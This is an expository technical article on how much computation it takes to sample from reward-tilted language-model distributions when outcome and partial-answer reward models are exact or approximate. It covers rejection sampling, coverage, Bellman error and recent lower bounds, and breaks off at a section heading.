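# How much computation it takes to sample from a reward-tilted language model when the reward model is exact or only approximate

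## What is a reward-tilted distribution, and what counts as cost?

A reward-tilted distribution reweights a language model's own distribution over answers so that high-reward answers become more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Reinforcement learning aims at this distribution when it trains a model for reward and penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour. Some newer methods try to sample from the same distribution without retraining, by using extra computation when the model answers a question. One such method draws many answers and keeps the best, and another steers the model step by step with scores for its unfinished answers. The amount of computation needed depends on what information the sampler can access and how accurate its scores are.

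### The target distribution

Fix a prompt. The base model, written π_ref, is the language model before anyone applies a reward. It writes an answer y in T steps, where a step may be a single token (a word or part of a word) or a longer block of text, and it gives the complete answer probability π_ref(y). A tilt weight τ(y), which is never negative, then multiplies that probability:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · τ(y) / Z

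Here Z is the average of τ(y) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The usual weight is τ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), where the outcome reward r(y) is the score of a complete answer and β > 0 is a temperature. Another common choice sets τ to 1 for acceptable answers, such as programs that pass their tests, and 0 for the rest. Then π* is the base model's distribution conditional on the answer being acceptable. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) treats both cases as the same problem of drawing from π* using samples from π_ref and the ability to look up τ.

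In a small example, an answer has two binary steps, and the base model gives each of the four possible answers, 00, 01, 10 and 11, a probability of 1/4. Only 11 is correct and earns reward 1; the others earn 0. With β = 1/ln 5, about 0.62, the weight of 11 is 5 and every other weight is 1. The average weight Z is 2, so the target gives 11 a probability of 5/8 and each wrong answer 1/8. Halving β raises the weight of 11 to 25 and its probability to about 0.89. A very large β leaves the base model almost unchanged.

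The exponential form comes from an optimisation problem. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over answers y drawn from p. It is zero only when p and q agree, and it generally changes if p and q swap places. The KL-regularised objective for a distribution π over answers is its expected reward minus a charge for departing from the base model:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

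Since r = β log τ, the right-hand side equals β times the average, under π, of log(π_ref(y)τ(y)/π(y)). The product π_ref(y)τ(y) is just Z·π*(y), which gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second vanishes only at π = π*, so the target is the unique maximiser. Rohatgi and colleagues use the identity in the form J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*), which means that a sampler's shortfall in the objective is exactly β times its KL divergence from the target. In the two-step example, the target scores 0.43 on the objective and the base model scores 0.25. A sampler that always returns 11 gets the full reward but scores 0.14, because the KL penalty cancels most of that reward.

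Most bounds on sampling use a different measure, total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the base model and the target above, it is 5/8 − 1/4 = 3/8, reached on the event "the answer is 11". If a sampler is within 1/10 of π* in total variation, its probability for any event is off by at most ten percentage points. KL(π‖π*) is stricter, because it is infinite if the sampler gives any probability to an answer that has probability zero under the target.

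### Why sample instead of taking the top answer

If the reward were exact and nothing else mattered, one could search for the highest-scoring answer, and π* concentrates on that answer as β shrinks. People usually choose a larger β to preserve abilities and variety in the base model that the reward does not measure. Some tasks also require a distribution of answers, such as generating varied, valid test cases.

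A more practical reason to sample is that reward scores contain errors. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rollout Roulette* that deterministic search with an imperfect reward model may discard promising partial answers too early. An earlier version of their paper, *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), reports that sampling methods scaled 4 to 16 times better with added computation than deterministic search did. This result comes from particular models and tasks, so it does not show that sampling is better in general.

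Choosing the highest-scoring partial answers can fail even when each score is exactly the average reward over all completions. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case that can be illustrated with answers of 20 random bits. A string that starts with 0 gets reward 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and reward 0 otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always gets 1/512. The average reward after a first bit of 0 is therefore 1/1024, half the reward after a first bit of 1. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial answers at each step. Unless that number is more than 512, it discards every string that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to reward returns an answer with reward 1 one time in three. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that beam search does better on other inputs, so the example shows only that neither method is always better.

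### The value function and the two kinds of coverage

Let s denote a partial answer and sa denote s followed by one more step a. The value function V*(s) is the average tilt weight of the complete answers that the base model would write from s. It equals Z for the empty answer and τ for a complete answer. In the two-step example, V* is 2 at the start, 1 after a first step of 0, and 3 after a first step of 1. The last value is the average of the weights of 10 and 11, which are 1 and 5.

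The value function converts the problem of drawing a whole answer into T small problems, because the target's own next-step probabilities are

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · V*(sa) / V*(s)

The first step of the example is therefore 1 with probability ½ · 3/2 = 3/4. After a 1, the second step is 1 with probability ½ · 5/3 = 5/6. The product is 5/8, the target probability of 11. Anyone with access to the exact values of V* could sample from the target about as easily as from the base model.

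Coverage measures how far the target departs from the base model. Sequence-level coverage is the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over complete answers. In the example, it is (5/8)/(1/4) = 2.5. Step-level coverage is the largest such ratio for a single next step, which equals the largest V*(sa)/V*(s) by the formula above. In the example, this ratio is 3/2 for a first step of 1 and 5/3 for a second 1 after it, so step-level coverage is 5/3.

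A complete answer's ratio is the product of its step ratios, so it can grow quickly with the number of steps. Suppose the target allows only the all-ones string. Sequence-level coverage is then 4 with two steps, 8 with three and 1,048,576 with twenty, while step-level coverage stays at 2. Rohatgi and colleagues use this gap to explain how scoring partial answers can reduce computation. The computation needed to sample whole answers scales with sequence-level coverage, whereas sampling step by step with an exact V* takes computation that scales with step-level coverage multiplied by roughly T.

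Exact values are rarely available, because computing V*(s) means averaging over an exponential number of completions. Practitioners instead use an approximate value model V̂, often called a process reward model. A common way to train one is to have the base model complete many partial answers, record the tilt weight of each completion, and fit a network to predict that weight from the partial answer.

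### Queries, lower bounds and access

Query complexity is the number of samples or model calls an algorithm makes, and it excludes computation between calls. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use it to measure computation in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* because it does not depend on the architecture of the language model or the reward model.

A lower bound on query complexity means that, for every algorithm with the stated access, there is some input on which the algorithm either makes at least a given number of queries or misses the target by more than a given total variation distance. Suppose that the base model writes 20 random bits and that only one hidden string has a non-zero tilt weight. If an algorithm draws N complete strings, checks them, and makes one blind guess if none is the hidden string, it has at most N + 1 chances in 2^20 of returning that string, averaged over where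 it might be. To come within total variation distance 1/3 of the target wherever the string lies, the algorithm needs about 700,000 draws, however it processes them. The bound does not show that solutions to real mathematics problems are this hard to find. It also does not apply to algorithms with other access, and one that reads V* as it writes the string can find it in 20 readings.

The kind of access a learner has to a model can change how many samples it needs, even when no reward is involved. In *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, Rege (2026) considers a learner trying to find one hidden path through a model that slightly favours the right next token along that path and chooses at random everywhere else. If every query must start a fresh answer from the beginning, the learner reaches the end of the path only by luck. With two possible tokens, a 60% preference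 for the right one and 50 steps, Rege's bound requires about 25 billion queries just to tell apart two models that differ at the last step, with a success rate of 2/3. This holds even if each query also returns the full next-token probabilities along the way. If the learner can return to a partial answer and sample the next token there, it recovers the whole path with 95% probability from about 17,000 samples.

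Work on reward-tilted sampling uses three access models. The least familiar comes from *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026). In this access model, the algorithm can request an estimate of the probability that an answer drawn from the target distribution begins with a given prefix (partial answer) s. The exact probability is π_ref(s)·V*(s)/Z, and the estimate replaces V* with V̂.

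| Access model | What a query returns | What it charges for | Set out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing and scoring complete answers | A fresh answer from the base model, with its probability and its reward | Each complete answer, whatever its length | Huang and colleagues |
| Sampling next steps while reading V̂ | A next step after a chosen partial answer, the base probability of a step, or the score V̂ of a partial answer | Each step sampled and each probability or score read | Rohatgi and colleagues |
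| Querying approximate prefix probabilities | An estimate of the target's probability that an answer begins with a chosen prefix | Each prefix queried | Golowich and colleagues |

Numbers from different rows need conversion before they can be compared, because one draw in the first row takes T steps in the second. Some lower bounds in the second model count only sampled steps and let the algorithm see all of V̂ without counting that access, which makes the bounds stronger. But they apply only to algorithms that have sampled every step of the answer they return.

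The second and third rows are more similar than they look. A single pass through a typical language model gives the base probability of an entire prefix, so that pass and one reading of V̂ supply everything in the estimate except Z. Golowich and colleagues point out that an algorithm doesn't need Z if multiplying all the estimates by a common factor would leave its behavior unchanged. Their sampling algorithms have this property, and their lower bound holds even when Z is known.

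### Two ways for a reward model to be wrong

"Approximate reward model" has two meanings in this literature, and the consequences differ completely.

In one case, the outcome reward is exact and only the values of partial answers are inaccurate. For example, a proof checker or a test suite can determine whether a finished answer is right, while a learned model estimates how promising half a proof is. Then V̂(y) = τ(y) for every complete answer y, but V̂(s) may differ from V*(s) for a partial answer s. The sampler can still query everything that determines the target distribution. If V̂ gives both first steps in the two-step example the same score, a sampler that follows V̂ starts with 1 with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4, a total variation error of 1/4. The sampler can correct this error by checking finished answers against τ, discarding some and drawing again, but this requires extra queries.

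In the other meaning, the outcome reward itself is wrong. The sampler can query an estimate r̂(y), perhaps from a network trained on human preferences, but not the true reward r*(y). If r̂ rewards 10 instead of 11, even a perfect sampler for the distribution that r̂ defines gives 11 a probability of 1/8, while the true target gives it 5/8. The total variation error is 1/2, and more queries to r̂ do not reduce it. Huang and colleagues describe this barrier as information-theoretic. Rohatgi and colleagues likewise note that their sampler cannot converge to π* without exact outcome scores.

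### Measures of error

The simplest measure of error in the estimated values of partial answers is uniform value error, a factor R such that V*(s)/R ≤ V̂(s) ≤ R·V*(s) for every partial answer s. If V̂ is 2 after a first step of 1, where the true value is 3, and V̂ is right everywhere else, then R = 1.5.

The condition concerns ratios because V̂ can differ from the true values by tiny amounts and still fail to guide the sampler. With the single hidden string of 20 bits, for example, V̂ could be zero for the first ten steps and correct afterwards, a case that Rohatgi and colleagues give for general length. No score is off by more than 1/1024, because the true values in those ten steps are at most 1/1024. But V̂ doesn't help the sampler until it has found the first ten bits by chance.

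The Bellman error measures how far V̂ is from its own average one step later, rather than from V*. At every partial answer, the exact value function V* equals its average after the next step, taken under the base model. When V̂ replaces V* in this equation, the relative gap is the larger side divided by the smaller, minus 1, and the Bellman error ε is the largest such gap over all partial answers. In the example above, V̂ is 2 after a first step of 1, and its average one step later is (1 + 5)/2 = 3, so ε = 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. According to *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, whether computation grows exponentially or polynomially with answer length depends on step-by-step errors of this kind.

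A bound on either uniform error or Bellman error gives only a loose bound on the other. When complete answers have exact scores, a Bellman error of ε keeps V̂ within a factor (1 + ε)^T of V*, because the errors at each step can multiply from the end of the answer back to the start. For T = 100, that factor is 2.7 at ε = 0.01 and about 130 at ε = 0.05. Conversely, if V̂ is within a factor R of V* everywhere, this guarantees only that 1 + ε is at most R². A value model can therefore be within a constant factor of the truth everywhere and still have a noticeable Bellman error at every step.

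Both measures depend on the worst partial answer, however rare, and models fit to data seldom come with such a guarantee. Rohatgi and colleagues use a weaker, average-case condition. They require that, at each length, the averages of V̂/V* and of V*/V̂ over prefixes drawn from the target both stay below a bound. With V̂ = 2 in place of 3, the averages after one step are 3/4 and 11/8. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, use the χ² divergence between the true distribution of prefixes and the one that V̂ implies. The χ² divergence of p from q is the average of p/q under p, minus one. Here it equals the product of the two averages minus one, or 1/32, so the two conditions are nearly the same. The χ² version has the advantage of ignoring any constant factor that multiplies every value of V̂, since such a factor doesn't affect the sampling probabilities.

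It matters that these averages are taken over the target. Averages over the base model are easier to estimate, but the prefixes the target favours may be so rare under the base model that V̂ could be useless on all of them with little effect on the average. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that an accuracy guarantee averaged over the base model is not enough for sampling unless the permitted error is exponentially small.

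Huang and colleagues measure how wrong an outcome reward is by its mean squared error, the average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² over complete answers from the base model. This matches how people train reward models, but it has the weakness just described. Suppose the base model writes 20 random bits, every answer has true reward 0, and r̂ wrongly gives one string reward 1. The mean squared error is then about one in a million. But with β near 0.07, that string's tilt weight is about 2^20, so even a perfect sampler for the distribution that r̂ defines returns it about half the time.

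## How many complete answers must be drawn when the reward is exact?

With an exact outcome reward and no scores for partial answers, a sampler can only draw complete answers and look up their rewards. This is enough to sample exactly from the target. The standard method is rejection sampling, which John von Neumann published in 1951. The average number of complete answers it draws equals the sequence-level coverage.

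### Rejection sampling and its cost

Let τ_max be the largest tilt weight that any answer has. The sampler repeats these steps:

1. Draw a complete answer y from the base model.
2. Look up its tilt weight τ(y).
3. Return y with probability τ(y)/τ_max. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

One round returns a particular answer y with probability π_ref(y)·τ(y)/τ_max. Since π_ref(y)·τ(y) = Z·π*(y), this equals

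π*(y) · Z/τ_max

The factor Z/τ_max is the same for every answer, so the returned answer follows π* exactly. Summing over all answers shows that a round succeeds with probability Z/τ_max, so the sampler needs τ_max/Z rounds on average. This average is the sequence-level coverage, C, because π*(y)/π_ref(y) = τ(y)/Z for every y. In the two-step example with weights 5, 1, 1 and 1, the sampler always accepts 11 and accepts any other answer one time in five. A round succeeds with probability 0.4, so the sampler needs 2.5 draws on average.

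A sampler with a fixed budget of N draws accepts none of them with probability (1 − 1/C)^N, which is at most e^(−N/C). If it then returns an arbitrary draw, its total variation distance from the target is at most that probability. A budget of C·ln(1/δ) draws therefore keeps the distance below δ. In the example, ten draws are enough for δ = 0.01. Halving δ adds only about 0.7·C draws, whereas doubling C doubles the budget.

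The sampler above requires the value of τ_max. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a variant that needs only an upper bound on C. It estimates Z from a first batch of draws and uses that estimate to set its acceptance probabilities. If M is at least 4C, the variant comes within δ of the target after at most 8M·ln(4/δ) + 1 queries. For the two-step example, this bound is 480 queries, compared with ten draws for the sampler above. The number of queries still grows in proportion to C.

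If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, every tilt weight lies between 1 and exp(R_max/β). The average weight Z is then at least 1, which gives

C = τ_max/Z ≤ exp(R_max/β)

The length of the answer does not appear in this bound. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.5, rejection sampling takes at most 7.4 draws on average. The bound rises to about 22,000 draws at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05.

The bound can also be far too high. If a fraction p of the base model's answers earn the top reward, then Z is at least p·τ_max, so C is at most 1/p however small β is. For example, if one answer in 50 earns the top reward, 50 draws are enough on average. C is therefore large only when β is small relative to the range of rewards and the base model rarely writes top-scoring answers.

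### A reward hidden on one string

Both conditions hold in a variant of the earlier hidden-string example, with T random bits and a reward of 1 on the secret string s and 0 elsewhere. The string s is uniformly random. An algorithm may draw any number of strings but can look up at most Q rewards. It may choose each string to look up based on the earlier results. The claim is that it looks up the reward of s with probability at most Q/2^T.

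To prove this, we run the algorithm with the same random choices on a dummy reward that is 0 on every string. The dummy run does not depend on s, and it looks up at most Q strings. The real run receives the same replies, all 0, until it looks up s, so it can look up s only if the dummy run does too. Since s is uniform and independent of the strings the dummy run looks up, this happens with probability at most Q/2^T. Draws from the base model do not help, because they have the same distribution for every s.

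As before, the algorithm can end by guessing a string it hasn't looked up, so it returns s with probability at most (Q + 1)/2^T. An algorithm that looks up Q different strings finds s with probability exactly Q/2^T, so the bound on finding s is tight. These probabilities are averages over the choice of s, so every algorithm has at least one s that it finds with probability at most Q/2^T.

Whether the search makes sampling hard depends on how often the target returns s. Its tilt weight is e^(1/β) and every other string has weight 1, so

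π*(s) = e^(1/β) / (e^(1/β) + 2^T − 1)

The target puts half its probability on s when e^(1/β) = 2^T − 1, so β = 1/ln(2^T − 1), or about 1.44/T. This is 0.072 for 20 bits and 0.0144 for 100 bits. A sampler within total variation distance 1/4 of that target must return s at least a quarter of the time, so it needs at least 2^T/4 − 1 look-ups, which is about 262,000 for 20 bits and 3 × 10^29 for 100 bits.

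For T = 20, the transition looks like this:

| β (rounded) | Tilt weight of s | Target probability of s | Sequence-level coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.144 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1,023 |
| 0.100 | 22,026 | 0.02 | 21,573 |
| 0.072 | 1,048,576 | 0.5 | 524,288 |
| 0.036 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 0.999999 | 1,048,575 |

If β stays fixed while T grows, the target probability of s shrinks towards zero and the base model becomes a good approximation to the target. The number of answers that must be drawn grows exponentially with T when β falls in proportion to 1/T. It also does so at a fixed β if the range of rewards grows in proportion to T, as it can when every step of an answer adds to the reward.

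The top row of the table shows a weakness of coverage as a measure of difficulty. Exact rejection sampling takes 1,023 draws in that case, but a sampler that ignored the reward would be off by only 0.001.

### Hiding the secret in the reward or in the base model

The hidden string is one extreme case, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the number of draws needed can scale with C across its whole range. They keep the uniform base model, set β = 1/ln C, and give reward 1 to a random set containing a fraction 10/C of all strings. A reward of 1 then multiplies a string's weight by C. The average weight Z lies between 10 and 11, so the target puts at least 90% of its probability on the rewarded strings.

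An algorithm that looks up at most C/40 rewards finds a rewarded string with probability at most 1/4. Unless it finds one, it behaves the same way on this task as on a second task in which every reward is 0 and the target is the base model. So for some choice of the rewarded set, its output distributions on the two tasks differ by at most 1/4. If each output distribution were within 1/4 of its target, the two targets would differ by at most 3/4, but they differ by at least 0.8 when C is at least 100. For such C, any algorithm that succeeds on every task with coverage up to C must look up more than C/40 rewards.

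With C = 1,000, the bound requires more than 25 look-ups, and rejection sampling on the same task takes about 91 draws on average. Without further information about the task, a better method could reduce this number only by a modest factor. The same argument covers the KL-regularised objective, but only for samplers whose shortfall is at most 1/(8 ln C), which is 0.018 for C = 1,000 with rewards between 0 and 1. The result therefore does not rule out samplers that use fewer look-ups and accept a larger shortfall.

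Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, study the easier task of returning any one valid string that the base model can produce. The probabilities of different valid strings do not matter. This suits proofs and programs, where one good answer is enough. They show that even this task can take exponentially many calls.

In this construction, the algorithm is given the rule for validity, that the string must contain an even number of ones, but not the base model's distribution. The base model generates T − 1 random bits and then sets the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret prefix, where it makes the number even. Only one valid string therefore has positive probability. The algorithm cannot return a string of zeros, although it is valid, because the base model almost certainly never generates it. Each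 call samples the next bit after any prefix the algorithm chooses, and reveals something about the secret prefix only if the chosen prefix matches it.

Botta and colleagues state a lower bound of 2^(T−1) expected calls. Trying the prefixes in random order finds the secret after about half that many calls on average, so the argument supports a bound of about 2^(T−2), which is still exponential. The result is stronger than the hidden-reward bound in one respect, because the algorithm may restart the base model from any partial answer and doing so does not help.

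A second theorem in the same paper does not depend on a secret. The base model gives every string positive probability, and a string is valid if the numbers it selects from a given list add up to a given total. Checking a string is fast, but finding a valid one is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Unlike a query bound, this result also covers algorithms that read the full description of the task, provided that P ≠ NP. It is a worst-case result, and the hard cases of this problem involve very large numbers.

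An algorithm that uses a checker for partial answers can also find valid answers without sampling from the target. Suppose a string of two random bits is valid if it contains at least one 0, and the algorithm writes one bit at a time, redrawing any bit that makes a valid string impossible. It always returns a valid string, but it returns 10 with probability 1/2 and 00 and 01 with probability 1/4 each, while the target gives each string probability 1/3. Botta and colleagues use the general version of this example to show that their method for finding valid strings does not sample from the conditional distribution.

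### When an approximate sample is enough

Coverage depends on the single worst answer, even if the target almost never returns it. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) study a sampler that may ignore such answers. It must pick one of N independent base draws so that the selected draw's distribution is within total variation distance ε of the target.

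If a base model writes 100 random bits, the reward is the fraction of ones, and β = 1/100, then each 1 multiplies the tilt weight by e, and the target makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.73. The all-ones string has the largest ratio of target to base probability, about 3.1 × 10^16, which is also the average number of draws that exact rejection sampling needs. But only 4.4% of strings drawn from the target have more than 80 ones. If the sampler rejects all such strings, the largest remaining weight is e^80, so it can accept every other string y with probability τ(y)/e^80. About 200 million draws then bring its output distribution within 0.1 of the target.

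A short argument shows how much further a cleverer rule could go. The chance that any of N draws lands in a set A is at most N·π_ref(A). Every rule that returns one of its draws therefore misses the target by at least

π*(A) − N·π_ref(A)

For N = 7 million and the set of strings with 78 or more ones, this difference is still above 0.1. The number of draws needed for an error of 0.1 is therefore between 7 million and 200 million. Block and Polyanskiy prove their lower bounds using the largest value of the difference over all sets A, which is a divergence.

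Their general results bound the number of draws using a divergence between the target and the base model. With the χ² divergence, on the order of χ²/ε draws are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With the KL divergence, the number that suffices is exponential in KL(π*‖π_ref)/ε, and the explicit version of the theorem has 4·KL/ε in the exponent. Their matching lower bounds show that some pairs of distributions with the given divergence need about this many draws, but a particular pair can need far fewer. For the 100 random bits, χ² is about 250 million and the explicit theorem guarantees that about 34 billion draws are enough, while the direct calculation gives 200 million.

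The ε appears in the exponent because some targets put a small share of their probability on answers the base model rarely produces. Sampling accurately from such a target can take many draws even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the target returns an answer from a special set 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model, which reaches that set once in 220,000 draws. The KL divergence is only about 0.9, but to get the error down to 0.05, the sampler must return special answers at least 5% of the time. By the inequality above, this takes at least 11,000 draws.

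### Estimating an average under the target

People often want an average under the target, such as the share of answers that contain an error, rather than a sample from it. Importance sampling estimates such an average from base-model draws by giving each draw y the weight π*(y)/π_ref(y). If Z is unknown, it uses the tilt weights and divides by their sum. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that this takes about exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)) draws, under a condition on how much the weights vary.

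Let Y be an answer from the target and let L be KL(π*‖π_ref). For a function f with root-mean-square size ‖f‖ under the target, N = e^(L+t) draws keep the average error of the estimate below

‖f‖ · ( e^(−t/4) + 2·√P[ln(π*(Y)/π_ref(Y)) > L + t/2] )

For the other direction, they consider the simplest function, which equals 1 everywhere. Its estimate is the average tilt weight in the sample divided by Z, so the correct value is 1. With only N = e^(L−t) draws, the estimate reaches 1 − δ with probability at most

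e^(−t/2) + P[ln(π*(Y)/π_ref(Y)) ≤ L − t/2] / (1 − δ)

Both bounds are useful only if the logarithm of the ratio is usually close to its average, L. When the ratio is a product of many independent factors, the logarithm's deviations from L are usually small relative to L. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with binomial distributions, and the 100 random bits fit their formula. For the bits, L is 11.1, so exp(L) is about 66,000, while the older rule based on the variance of the weights gives about 250 million draws. But the standard deviation of the log ratio is 4.4, so estimates improve from poor to good over several orders of magnitude in the number of draws. For the special set that holds 10% of the target, the log ratio does not concentrate at all, and exp(L) is about 2.5, which is far too few draws to find the set.

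These theorems also do not give the number of draws needed for a single accurate sample. With 66,000 draws, any rule that picks one of the drawn 100-bit strings still has an output distribution at least 0.4 from the target in total variation. Conversely, one perfect sample from the target provides little information about an average, because a single answer either contains an error or does not.

We also cannot reliably tell from the draws alone whether we have enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the sample variance. In the example of the hidden 20-bit string, Z is 2 at β = 0.072, but 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss s. Every weight in the sample is then 1, so the estimated variance is zero even though the estimate of Z is half its true value.

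### How far a sample can be tilted

Importance weights can also turn the whole sample into an approximation of the target, by giving each draw a probability proportional to its tilt weight. Iyer, Mandal and colleagues study how strongly one can tilt a sample this way in *Fundamental limits for weighted empirical approximations of tilted distributions* (2025; AISTATS 2026). For a one-dimensional quantity, such as the reward, they measure error by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two distributions in the probability of falling below any given threshold. Making this distance small is a weaker requirement than making total variation over answers small, because N draws can have nearly the right spread of rewards while containing only a tiny share of the possible answers.

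The number of draws needed, N, depends on the ratio M = E[τ²]/E[τ]², where both averages are over the base model and M equals 1 plus the χ² divergence. The tilted sample becomes accurate when N grows faster than M. For rewards with an upper limit, Iyer and colleagues also analyze smaller N, assuming that the chance of a reward within x of the limit falls off roughly like a power of x. If N grows in proportion to M, a random error remains however large both become. If N grows more slowly than M, the tilted sample behaves like its highest-reward draw, the answer best-of-n would return.

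Under that assumption, M grows only polynomially in 1/β. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, M is about 1/(2β), or 50 at β = 0.01. Rejection sampling also needs only about 100 draws on average, because about 1% of draws have a reward within 0.01 of the maximum. The general bound, exp(R_max/β), is much larger at e^100.

The hidden-string example is consistent with this result, even though its reward also has an upper limit. The assumption about rewards near the limit excludes cases where all the reward is on one isolated string, and here that string also becomes rarer as T grows. With 20 bits and β = 0.072, M is about 262,000, and it doubles with each additional bit if β falls to keep the target returning s half the time. The polynomial bound applies when β shrinks for a fixed distribution of rewards. It does not cover increasingly long tasks on which the base model succeeds less often.

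Iyer and colleagues argue that when rewards have no upper limit, the number of draws must grow faster than any power of 1/β. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, M is infinite for β between 1 and 2, and the target does not exist for β of 1 or less because Z is infinite. If rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, the target exists at every β, but M equals exp(1/β²), which is about 72 billion at β = 0.2.

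## What does a constant-factor error in scoring partial answers cost?

Scores for partial answers can avoid the exponential computation needed to draw and check complete answers. If the scores equal the exact values V*, about T queries are enough for an answer of T steps. If the score of each partial answer may be wrong by a constant factor, some targets require almost T² queries, even when every complete answer has an exact score.

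### Sampling with exact values

The base model begins an answer with s with probability π_ref(s), and V*(s) is the average tilt weight of the completions, so the target begins an answer with s with probability π_ref(s)·V*(s)/Z. Dividing this probability for sa by the one for s gives the next-step rule introduced earlier:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · V*(sa) / V*(s)

A sampler that applies the rule T times returns y with a probability that is the product of T such factors. Every value between the first and the last appears once above the line and once below it, so they cancel:

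π_ref(y) · V*(y) / V*(empty answer) = π_ref(y) · τ(y) / Z = π*(y)

The output follows the target exactly, and the sampler never has to discard a finished answer.

With a fixed alphabet, the sampler can query V* for every possible next step, so it needs the size of the alphabet times T queries. With two symbols and exact prefix probabilities, one query per step is enough, because the probabilities of the two continuations add up to the probability of the partial answer before them. If a step is a whole sentence, the sampler can't list every possibility, so it can draw a step from the base model and accept it with probability proportional to V*(sa)/V*(s). The number of queries then scales with step-level coverage times roughly T.

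With exact values, sampling step by step can take exponentially less computation than drawing complete answers, even when the target contains many answers. Suppose the base model picks each symbol uniformly from four, and a rule that depends on the earlier symbols allows two of them. The target gives each allowed symbol probability 1/2, while the base model gives it 1/4, so step-level coverage is 2. An acceptable answer of T symbols has probability 1/2^T under the target and 1/4^T under the base model, so sequence-level coverage is 2^T. With T = 30, rejection sampling on complete answers takes about a billion draws on average. A sampler with exact values can reject a forbidden symbol immediately, because V* is zero after it, and redraw only that symbol. This takes two draws per step on average, or 60 symbol draws for the whole answer.

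In general, no algorithm can use far fewer than T queries. Suppose the target distribution puts all its probability on one unknown string of T bits. Every exact prefix probability is then 0 or 1, so each query returns a single bit. A deterministic algorithm that makes q queries can receive at most 2^q different sequences of replies, so it can return at most that many strings. With T − 1 queries, it is right for at most half of the 2^T possible targets, and a randomized algorithm does no better on average over these targets. But a sampler within total variation distance 1/10 must return the right string at least 90% of the time, so it needs at least T queries.

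### From counting to sampling

When V̂ replaces V* in the next-step rule, the cancellation fails. To make the next-step probabilities add up to one, the sampler must divide by the average of V̂ after the next step, and this average may differ from V̂(s). At each partial answer along the way, a factor is left over:

V̂(s) / (average of V̂ one step later)

In the earlier two-step example, where V̂ is 2 instead of 3 after a first step of 1, the leftover factor is 2/3, and the sampler returns 11 with probability 5/9 instead of 5/8. If every value estimate is within a factor of R of the true value, each leftover factor is between 1/R² and R², but these factors can compound over T steps. Their product can grow exponentially with T when R = 2, but it stays below e², about 7.4, when R = 1 + 1/T. In that case, a sampler can correct for it by rejecting some finished answers.

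Computer scientists encountered this difficulty in the 1980s as a question about counting. If the base model is uniform and the tilt weight is 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest, V*(s) is the fraction of completions of s that are valid, so finding it amounts to counting valid completions. For example, a valid answer might colour the vertices of a graph so that neighbours always differ. Once s has fixed the first few colours, counting the ways to colour the rest is a smaller problem of the same kind. Problems with this property are called self-reducible. Exact counting is intractable for many of them, but approximate counting is sometimes feasible, and an approximate count gives a V̂ with bounded error.

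Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani studied the link between approximate counting and sampling in 1986, but their method of turning counts into samples amplified errors in the counts. Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair avoided this in 1989 with a random walk that can delete the latest piece of a partial answer as well as add a new one. Researchers have since used the link between counting and sampling to estimate the permanent of a matrix, sample graph colourings and simulate models of magnetism.

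With a constant-factor error, the walk takes about T² moves to settle, up to logarithmic factors. It is then at a complete answer only about 1/T of the time, so producing one takes about T³ moves. Making the walk stay longer at complete answers reduces the total to about T², an improvement that Rohatgi and colleagues credit to Hayes and Sinclair (2010), in *Liftings of tree-structured Markov chains (extended abstract)*. Particle methods later matched this total.

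Hayes and Sinclair also asked whether an algorithm could approximately sample from the target using a number of queries that grows more slowly than T². The question was still open fifteen years later, in 2025, when Rohatgi and colleagues wrote that T² growth might be unavoidable, at least for algorithms like theirs. Their algorithm generalises the 1989 walk to language models.

### The near-quadratic lower bound

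In June 2026, Golowich and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on T² queries by more than logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers answers of T bits and a V̂ that is exact on complete answers and within a constant factor of V* on partial ones. If an algorithm's number of queries grows more slowly than T²/log² T, it fails to come within total variation distance 1/10 of the target for at least one such problem.

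The full statement has a parameter γ between 1/T and 1, which controls the size of the error. V̂ is within a factor R = (1 + γ)² of V* on every partial answer. For a small constant c and all sufficiently long answers, an algorithm that makes

c · γ² · T² / (log² T · log²(2/γ))

queries cannot come within γ/8 of every target. With γ = 0.8, V̂ is within a factor 3.24 and the required distance is 1/10.

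The lower bound holds even if the algorithm makes random choices, picks each query after seeing the earlier results, and does unlimited computation between queries, so it comes entirely from how little information each query provides. It matches the T² upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The sampler needs about one query per step when the values are exact, but with a constant-factor error it needs at least T/log² T queries per step on some targets, up to a constant.

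The result is a worst-case bound, and the hard targets have random features that are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. A learned value model's errors could be easier to correct. Outside researchers have also had only a few months to check the proof. Golowich and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 suggested first drafts for several of the proofs, and that they verified all of them.

### A hidden first bit

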